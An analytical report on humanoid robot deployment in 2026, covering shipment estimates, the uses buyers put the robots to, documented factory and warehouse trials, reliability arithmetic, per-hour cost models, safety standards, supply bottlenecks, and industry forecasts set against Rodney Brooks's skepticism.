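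AgiBot's production offers a partial check. The company had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, close to the roughly 19,300 that Counterpoint's estimates add up to since the start of 2025. That sum assumes AgiBot's share in the third quarter was 28.8%, as the industry site HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported. Counterpoint may well get its numbers from AgiBot, however. The match also means that the committee's extra robots can't have come from AgiBot, the largest maker. Until the committee publishes a breakdown by company, the research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is the better guide.

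### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint divides the first half's shipments by use. The robot numbers below apply its percentages to a total of 22,500.

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | About 63% | 14,200 |
| Service and guidance, including shops | 19% | 4,300 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

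IDC's breakdown looks similar, with about 69% of humanoids going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Chinese makers built 95% of the robots, and customers in China took about 78%.

Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, whereas Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics groups total only 37%. To reach 70%, Smart Analytics Global would have to count about half of Counterpoint's largest group as commercial. That is conceivable, since companies can earn money by renting out dancing robots for events, though this isn't factory work.

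Many of the robots in the largest group need little of what a model like GR00T offers. A dancing humanoid can perform with just a recorded routine and a simulation-trained controller. In data production, a person usually teleoperates the robot to record data. Leju's robots, for example, work in several centers that collect data and train humanoids. Laboratory robots run whatever researchers load onto them. Rising shipments are therefore good evidence that makers can build humanoids that balance, but much weaker evidence that the robots can work on their own.

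Service work in parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the increase in shipments in the third quarter, Eastmoney reported. An AgiBot robot performs a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai, and Mitsubishi Estate has put AgiBot humanoids into its Tokyo headquarters. The Chinese maker Galbot runs robots in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan. Counterpoint describes unmanned pharmacies as places to gather training data as well as sell medicine, so even a slow robot there may be useful to its maker.

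AgiBot's deliveries hardly changed. Its share of third-quarter deliveries works out to about 4,600 robots, compared with an average of 4,850 per quarter over the previous two, so the growth came from other makers.

### The best-documented factories and warehouses

The table lists five cases with a named robot and a known kind of work. In every case, the results come from the company that makes the robot or its software. A dash means the company gave no figure. The published results leave out how many robots shared the work.

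| Robot and site | Task | Output | Period | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit at GXO, Georgia | Moving plastic totes to a conveyor | 100,000 totes | June 2024 to November 2025 | — |
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | Loading sheet metal for welding | 90,000 parts | 11 months, 1,250 running hours | 84 seconds per cycle |
| Apptronik's Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz, Hungary and Germany | Sorting parts into assembly order | — | — | — |
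| AgiBot's G2 at Longcheer and Joyson, China | Work on electronics and car-part lines | — | — | — |
| UBTech's Walker S in Chinese plants | Handling, sorting, assembling and inspecting parts | — | — | — |

**Digit.** GXO, a logistics company, pays for Digit as a commercial service, which makes this one of the few humanoid jobs outside a trial. The 100,000 totes that Agility reported average about 200 a day over the 17 months, including the slow start. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds would move 200 in a little over an hour. Agility trains Digit's whole-body controller in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). Although NVIDIA calls it a foundation model, it does the job of a controller such as SONIC, not that of GR00T. Agility's conventionally programmed fleet software assigns the totes.

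Digit also works for Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts. Schaeffler has a financial interest in the robot's success because it has invested in Agility and, according to HumanoidMegaHub, is putting €400 million into humanoids. A third site will follow in 2027, when the farm-equipment maker AGCO puts Digits on the production floor of its Kansas factory.

**Figure at BMW.** Figure, an American start-up, published the most complete numbers of the five when it retired the Figure 02 in November 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture, where other robots welded them. It had 37 seconds of each 84-second cycle to load the fixture, and it helped build more than 30,000 cars. If each car took one cycle, that would have taken about 700 hours at full speed, but Figure's robots ran for 1,250. Some of the extra time must have been spent waiting for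 the line, and some must come from the months before the robots reached their target speed.

Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift but didn't publish how many there were in total. It says its own neural networks produce the robot's movements, but the results don't show how much conventional programming supported them. The task resembles ordinary factory automation, since the same few parts arrive in the same place all day.

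The Apollo 2 robots tested at Mercedes-Benz clearly use a foundation model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to handle parts. They moved parts such as metal brackets from mixed bins into other bins in the order the assembly line needs them. According to Le Fil Robotique, they did this in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Google calls the trial a proof of concept, not a large commercial deployment. The robots had a 96% success rate, but without a comparison to a human worker or an ordinary robot cell, it doesn't show whether Mercedes-Benz would gain by switching.

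Sorting parts into sequence is a reasonable job for a learned model, because the parts are jumbled and the mixture changes. Factories now use both people and specialized equipment to do it. Google also tested a slower mode in which the model reasons before it moves. In Google's own evaluations, this mode raised the number of tasks completed by 33% with obstacles present and by 43% with people nearby.

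**AgiBot.** G2 robots already do production work on a consumer electronics line at Longcheer, according to AGIBOT, and Counterpoint reports groups of them at the car-parts maker Joyson as well. In one of its factory deployments, the robots told good products from bad ones with 100% success by the company's account, as the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported. Without a count, that figure says little. When n attempts all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

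3 / n

at 95% confidence. After 100 products the limit is 3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. Recognizing a bad product is also easier than handling it without a drop.

The set-up time is more informative. AgiBot's first workstation took about four months to go live, and later copies took one to two weeks. The copies reuse the engineers' adjustments from the first workstation, so the shorter time applies to repeating a job, not learning a new one. AgiBot develops its own foundation models, but neither the company nor Counterpoint makes clear how much of the work on these lines those models do.

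**UBTech**, based in Shenzhen, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, Liao reported, and Counterpoint puts its deliveries in the first half of 2026 at about a thousand. Its customers are mostly carmakers and electronics factories, but some orders come from data-collection centers, so not every robot sold goes to a production line. Liao says the lines where Walker S robots have worked are trial lines, which is hard to reconcile with the Committee of 100's claim, at the same conference, that the industry had moved past small trials into routine use. Counterpoint's forecast that more pilots would become large deployments in the second half of the year also implies that many were still pilots in August.

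UBTech has signed an agreement with Airbus too, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

Other Chinese cases differ mainly in their software. Galbot, which tested its robots on the battery maker CATL's lines in March, builds separate vision-language-action models for industrial jobs. The Beijing company X-Humanoid pairs its own robot software with a language model from State Grid, the national electricity company. Its humanoids read a work order, walk to the right electrical cabinet and inspect it, and X-Humanoid says such robots already operate in several provinces, as Tao and Zhang reported. The language model plans the work, and inspection avoids most of the difficult contact involved in sorting or assembly.

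In Europe, Agile Robots and Audi are piloting humanoids on a task that workers do a million times a day. According to HumanoidMegaHub, Swiss start-up Embodied AI launched AIR, a wheeled humanoid that people operate remotely from the first day, and reports 98% reliability in factories. A remote operator can make a robot useful before its policy is ready, and each shift adds recordings to the training data. But a success rate achieved with a person in control measures the robot's hardware and the operator, not its policy.

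### Tesla's Optimus and 1X's NEO

Tesla and the Norwegian-American company 1X get far more public attention than their robots' documented work would explain.

Tesla plans to ship Optimus in 2027 and is converting part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to build it, HumanoidMegaHub reported. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was still in development and wasn't yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories, where the robots were mostly learning. Tesla trains its own neural networks for Optimus, using teleoperation and video of people, and has published no results that would allow a comparison with Digit or Figure 02. Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

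1X sells NEO, a humanoid for the home. When it opened orders in October 2025, the company promised the first deliveries for 2026 and said NEO would do some chores by itself. For others, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls it remotely. The company said owners approve each session and can mark parts of the home as off limits. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the robot that month, and a remote operator controlled it for every task she saw. Loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

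NEO's learned policy is supposed to take over more chores as recordings from real kitchens accumulate. Until then, a buyer watching the robot put a cup in the sink can't tell from the movement alone whether a model or a person is controlling it.

### Learned policies on other robots

Humanoids are still a tiny share of the world's robots. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that pace, about two weeks of installations equal Counterpoint's total for humanoids in the first half of 2026. According to federation figures cited by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, more than five million industrial robots are now in use, and companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

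Learned models reached commercial warehouses first on robots simpler than humanoids. Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines Goldberg used as an example, announced a model called PRIME-1 in January 2025. Ambi trained it on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of its own machines' work, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Ambi Robotics Deploys PRIME-1* (2025). The model judges the shape and position of packages, chooses how to pick them and checks quality. This work doesn't require legs or fingers, and a missed parcel comes back for another try.

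The largest example is Amazon, which has built a robot model with 62 billion parameters and already runs it on 500 robots, HumanoidMegaHub reported in December. The model is about 12 times the size of Physical Intelligence's π0.7. Five hundred robots would be a large humanoid deployment, but Amazon passed a million robots in mid-2025 (Francis, 2025, *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*), so the model runs on about one in 2,000 of them.

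Amazon uses another foundation model, DeepFleet, much more widely. It coordinates the routes of mobile robots in more than 300 buildings, and Amazon expected it to make their travel 10% more efficient. DeepFleet doesn't control how robot arms pick up products.

Some of Amazon's other projects have been short-lived. In October 2025 the company presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*). By 25 February 2026, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations but kept the underlying technology for other work.

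## How fast deployment can grow

A robot that passes a trial may still fail too often, or cost too much, for the customer to order a hundred more. Safety rules may keep it behind a fence, and its maker may be short of parts. Rough estimates of each limit show which improvements would help most.

### How failures add up

In many jobs, every step has to succeed. If a robot completes each step with probability p and can't repair a failed one, it completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. The last column of the table covers a one-step job that the robot repeats 60 times an hour.

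| Success per step | Success on a 20-step job | Time between failures, one step a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 100 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 17 hours |

At the same failure rate, a faster robot fails more often per hour. The Canadian company Sanctuary AI announced a success rate above 99.5% at plugging in wires for a car-parts supplier, with a cycle time of 2.54 seconds. That is about 1,400 attempts an hour, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean about seven failures an hour.

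A failure matters much less if the robot can carry on without help, so the intervention rate is a better measure than the success rate. The best long run on record is by Dyna Robotics' DYNA-1, a pair of arms rather than a humanoid. *Where autonomy works*, an early 2026 review by Epoch AI, reports that it folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human intervention. It spoiled about five napkins and kept going. Dyna's robot then folded over 200,000 towels in three months at a commercial laundry, and 99% passed the quality check. Roboticists told Epoch AI that reliability in warehouse picking exceeds 99% and may reach 99.9%.

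Humanoids have achieved less so far. Maxam (2026) reported in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the robots' success rate at the company's car factory rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July. In November, two of them sorted parts for eight hours without a reported malfunction. But Xiaomi declined to say how many parts they sorted (Neely, 2026, *Automation exception logs (robotics)*), so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

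AgiBot was more open about a 24-hour test in a Shanghai convenience store the same month. Four of its six robots finished. Of the other two, one couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and the other couldn't stock shelves. The six robots handled 1,730 tasks in total, or roughly one every five minutes per robot. Eight AgiBot robots ran around the clock from 23 to 28 June on a tablet production line, where the surroundings change less than in a store, China Daily reported after interviewing company executives.

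AgiBot has since proposed a measure of useful work called Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a person's. A hundred robots that each work autonomously for ten hours at half a person's output would count as 500 human hours. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, warns that the autonomous hours are the weak point, because time with the power on can include operator interventions, resets and pauses for overheated motors to cool.

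Homes are much harder. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's Helix 2.5 completed whole household tasks in 56% of trials across 30 unfamiliar homes. If a task had ten steps, a 56% success rate would mean about 94% success on each step. Reaching 95% on the whole task would take 99.5% on each step, or about a tenth as many failures.

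### What an hour of robot work costs

A slow robot has to run longer to do what a person does in an hour. The cost of replacing one hour of human work is therefore

cost = (price / working life + upkeep + supervision share × wage) / relative speed

If a robot sells for $40,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, its purchase price comes to $4 an hour. Maintenance adds $2 an hour, and a person paid $30 an hour who spends a tenth of their time on the robot adds $3. The robot then costs $9 for each hour it runs. If it works at half a person's speed, it costs $18 for each human hour it replaces.

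Actual prices vary widely. Epoch AI lists the Unitree G1 at $13,500, 1X's NEO at $20,000 and Figure's humanoid at $130,000. *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*, from the investment bank William Blair, puts the current price at about $100,000. Liao reported that UBTech earned about 820 million yuan, including services, from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, which works out to 760,000 yuan each, or a little over $100,000.

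There is little evidence on how long humanoid robots last. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that one Sawyer, an upper-body robot from Rethink Robotics, had logged 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025. Rodney Brooks founded Rethink Robotics. Sawyer had no legs, so a walking robot may wear out sooner.

Epoch AI found that robots usually take three to ten times as long as people to do a task. DYNA-1 folded napkins at about 60% of human speed, and a Figure humanoid sorted packages at about 25%. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids match human speed at inserting connectors.

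The table changes one input of the $18 example at a time.

| Input | New value | Cost per human hour replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 | $14 |
| Price | $100,000 | $30 |
| Working life | 35,000 hours | $12 |
| Supervision | 1% of a person's time | $13 |
| Supervision | One teleoperator per robot | $72 |
| Speed | Same as a person | $9 |
| Speed | A quarter of a person's | $36 |

Speed matters most because a robot working at half human speed takes two hours to do an hour of human work, which doubles every other cost. Even a free robot would cost $10 per hour of human work at half speed and $20 at quarter speed. The website Live in the Future estimates that a warehouse worker costs an American employer about $30 an hour and a car worker about $40. A $100,000 robot would roughly match the warehouse worker's cost at half speed, but would cost $60 at quarter speed.

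The supervision share depends on reliability. Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour and a person needs five minutes to deal with each failure. At 95% success, failures take up a quarter of the person's time, and the cost is $27. At 99% the cost falls to $15, and at 99.9% to about $12. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves little in wages, but the formula leaves out broken parts and stopped production lines, which may matter more to a carmaker than wages.

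Epoch AI argues that a slow robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. This lowers the cost per hour only if the robot becomes obsolete before it wears out. If it is obsolete after three years, it will have worked about 6,000 hours at $23 an hour on a single daily shift, or about 18,000 hours at $14 an hour on 20-hour days. A G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, according to Live in the Future's *Humanoid robot cost*, so long days require swappable batteries or a cable.

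Most published forecasts are far below $18 an hour. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) gives about $2 an hour for a robot costing $20,000 to $30,000. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* gives 25 cents an hour, before electricity and upkeep, for a $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years. At half speed and with 10% supervision, these estimates rise to $10 and $6.50. The low figures depend more on assuming a fast, unsupervised robot than a cheap one.

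Price is also less disputed than the forecasts suggest. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks expects robots to become perhaps four times cheaper at best, because a machine that lifts real loads can't shrink as a computer chip does. A fourfold cut from $100,000 gives $25,000, in the middle of Roland Berger's range. Live in the Future, by contrast, concludes that humanoids are already cheaper than workers in most rich countries, partly by assuming that hardware costs fall 40% every year. Goldman Sachs, the source of the 40% figure, had described a fall over a single year. Repeated for six years, it would cut the average price from $114,700 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2030, whereas the research firm IDTechEx projects $37,000 for 2030.

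### Working near people

Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. A humanoid that loses power falls over and could land on the person who pressed the button. Rethink's engineers had a milder version of this problem, because an unpowered arm could drop onto someone. They solved it with a circuit that uses the current from the turning motors to brake them. Brakes alone wouldn't keep a humanoid from falling in mid-step, because it would still topple with its joints locked.

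A 68-kilogram humanoid with its center of mass 90 centimeters up releases roughly 500 to 600 joules when it falls, about eight times the energy of a 35-kilogram robot walking at 2 meters per second. This is partly why small humanoids look harmless in videos. Brooks points out in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that doubling a robot's dimensions makes it eight times as heavy. It also has twice as far to fall, so the energy of a fall rises sixteenfold. He advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot.

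Existing safety standards don't cover this danger. According to the proposal for a new one, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, the one for industrial robots (ISO 10218) doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots (ISO 13482) doesn't apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO, the international standards organization, lists it as a committee draft, which national bodies are reviewing, with a full draft and further votes still to come. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a robot component maker that belongs to the standard's working group. That would put completion in mid-2028.

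Even then, the standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public. It will not cover homes or robots that a remote operator steers all the time. A second part, on how to install robots safely for a particular job, is planned for later.

ISO revised its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. The revision added the limits on force and pressure for contact with people, which used to be in a separate document, and replaced the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications", according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*. The new wording matters to buyers because a robot arm that is gentle enough by itself may be dangerous when it holds a sheet of metal, so the factory has to assess the whole job. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China's national standard as the only complete one specifically for humanoids, and says it certifies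 the robot's intelligence, whereas North American rules certify the workspace. A company that sells in both China and North America will have to meet both sets of requirements.

For now, the accepted solution is a work cell that keeps people away from the robot. This works for moving totes, but it weakens the argument for a human shape, because a factory that has to clear an area of people could put a wheeled robot there instead. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appeared to speak for Agility called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot safe enough to leave the cell, which would mean late 2027, but Brooks was not convinced.

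### Parts, factories and production targets

William Blair estimates that actuators, the units of motor and gears that move the joints, make up more than half the cost of building a humanoid. A million robots with as many joints as NVIDIA's reference humanoid would need tens of millions of small, precise actuators.

Hands are the hardest part to make durable. 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla says the same of Optimus, whose roughly 10,000 parts include custom gears for the hands. A hand that closes once a minute around the clock closes more than 500,000 times a year. Laboratory success rates for five-fingered hands don't measure whether the fingers can withstand that much use.

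The motors also need strong neodymium magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on magnets were affecting Optimus. Such controls are a bigger problem than the quantity of magnets needed. At 3.5 kilograms per robot, a common industry estimate, a million humanoids would use 3,500 tonnes, or less than 2% of world production.

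Factories can expand quickly once the parts arrive. AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots and six months to build the next 10,000. Its head of supply chain, Zhan Kun, said in July that the main bottleneck was finding jobs where the robots pay for themselves, and that chip supply was another challenge. UBTech's figures fit this. The company could build more than 6,000 robots a year by the end of 2025 but delivered about a thousand in the first half of 2026, about a third of what it could have built in that time. In September it opened another plant, designed to build more than 10,000 a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

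Companies' production forecasts have a poor record.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla, January 2025: 10,000 Optimus robots that year | At most about 800 installed |
| Tesla: Optimus V3 in the first quarter of 2026 | Volume production about eight months behind plan |
| AgiBot, July 2026: 40,000 to 50,000 shipments that year | About 14,300 in nine months |

AgiBot would have to ship more than 25,000 robots in the fourth quarter to reach the low end of its forecast, over five times as many as in the third. It has still grown, and it has come much closer to its forecast than Tesla came to its own.

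尝鲜派 (2026), in *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*, describes Tesla's slipping dates for Optimus and reports Musk's view that making the robots in volume is at least ten times as hard as designing them. Tesla started its Fremont line in October 2026 with a design capacity of a million robots a year, but has not disclosed its output. Musk now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). The first outside customers are due to get their robots at about the same time. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists the hands, durability and AI as causes of the delay.

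### What driverless taxis suggest

In 1987 Brooks heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in one of Google's cars on a California highway. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By August 2026 it had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, according to Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. The public service came 33 years after the early demonstration and eight years after Brooks rode in a car that could already handle a highway.

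Waymo's cars still depend on people. Remote staff respond to the cars' requests for help, others talk to passengers, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but some stopped to request confirmation, and so many requests came in at once that replies were delayed and the waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo also pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents.

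The power cut exposes a weakness in the cost formula. One person can look after ten robots that each need 10% of that person's time only if the robots fail at different times. If the lighting in a hall changes or a software update contains a fault, all ten may stop together, and nine will have to wait for help.

Robots are in some ways easier to deploy than self-driving cars. A robot in a cell can stop when its confidence is low, and dropping a bracket is far less dangerous than crashing a car. The customer can also choose one easy job for the robot, whereas a taxi has to take people where they want to go. But a robot has to handle objects, which a car mostly just has to avoid. Waymo could also buy finished cars from established manufacturers, while humanoid makers are still developing their robots' hands.

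### The forecasts and who makes them

Goldman Sachs forecast in early 2024 that the humanoid market would reach $38 billion in 2035, with about 1.4 million robots shipped that year, or about $27,000 per robot. It based the estimate on falling component costs and demand from factories. The shipment forecast no longer looks ambitious, because growth of 43% a year would reach it if 2026 ends at around 55,000 shipments. But few of today's humanoids do factory work, so the forecast depends on factory demand that has barely started.

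Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that about a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, in a market worth $5 trillion a year including repairs and supply chains. It based the projection on the jobs humanoids could do and expected slow adoption until the mid-2030s. Both banks earn money when robot companies sell shares, so they have a reason to forecast a large market.

Jensen Huang told journalists in March 2025 that the problem was "a few years away", as Scientific American reported. He has a financial interest, since his company sells the chips for it. Brooks wrote six months later that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has an interest too, since his company Robust.AI builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, some of whom have asked him why anyone would still fund wheeled robots.

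Brooks bases his case on touch, which video does not record. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long when her fingertips were numbed. Brooks adds that learning from raw data succeeded for speech, images and text only because engineers had found good ways to represent each of them, and nobody has done this for touch. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, while a robot's policy goes straight from sensing to movement.

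Results since then have weakened the argument about video more than the one about touch. GR00T 2's success at installing memory modules is hard to reconcile with the claim that video of people teaches no dexterity. But precise insertion improved after reinforcement learning gave the robot feedback from contact. Supervisory models that break a job into steps also supply some of the planning that Brooks found missing. His prediction that deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" until 2036 could still come true, because human hands are a very high standard, though a robot can be useful well below it.

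Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every year. By his own account, he has been slightly too optimistic overall. But in most of the predictions he has confirmed, he said that something would happen no earlier than a certain year, and such predictions come true whenever progress is slow. His record is therefore good for judging hype but less useful for telling when a technology will arrive. Some of his complaints from January 2026 were also out of date or soon would be. He wrote that humanoids' batteries last minutes rather than hours and that the robots can't get up after a fall, but NVIDIA's reference humanoid runs for about three hours, and several simulation-trained controllers can stand a G1 back up, though not reliably.

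Surveys of experts have been no more accurate. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee, and the median estimate was about six years. Ten years later, the best general robots take around five times as long as people to fold towels.

### The case for a faster path

The strongest evidence that deployment can grow faster is the fall in set-up time. GR00T 2 used five demonstrations, and AgiBot quickly copied its first workstation. Epoch AI reports that the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials and found that one pretrained model, after fine-tuning, matched or beat specialist policies on nearly every task. In Figure's home tests, Helix succeeded 56% of the time with data on human behavior and 9% without it.

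The cost calculation should also include set-up. If engineers spend $50,000 fitting a robot to one job, and the robot works for 10,000 hours at half human speed, set-up adds $10 to the cost of replacing each human hour. Cutting the engineering cost to a fifth would save $8 of that, a bigger saving than halving the price of the $40,000 robot. AI can probably do much of this work, as it already did in MicroAGI's cable project and Anthropic's robot-dog test. Both companies sell or depend on the AI they describe, but current models are best at writing and testing code.

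Robots also improve after they are sold, because the maker can send a better policy to its whole fleet overnight. The failure rate of Xiaomi's robots fell from 9.8% to 2% in four months. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would drop below 0.1% by about March 2027, from one failure every 50 attempts to one every 1,000.

The pace may not hold, because the remaining failures tend to come from rare events, which take longer to find. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure to show 99.9% reliability. That takes one robot 50 hours at 60 attempts an hour. Fifty robots can do it in an hour, but if they are all in the same hall, they work under the same lighting and with the same parts.

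Better software won't shorten some delays. Testing whether a hand lasts 10,000 hours takes 417 days of continuous running, unless engineers can speed up the wear without changing how the hand wears out. The safety standard also still has to be voted through. If the models suddenly improved, deployment would therefore grow first on arms and wheeled robots, which are already certified and can use many of the same policies.
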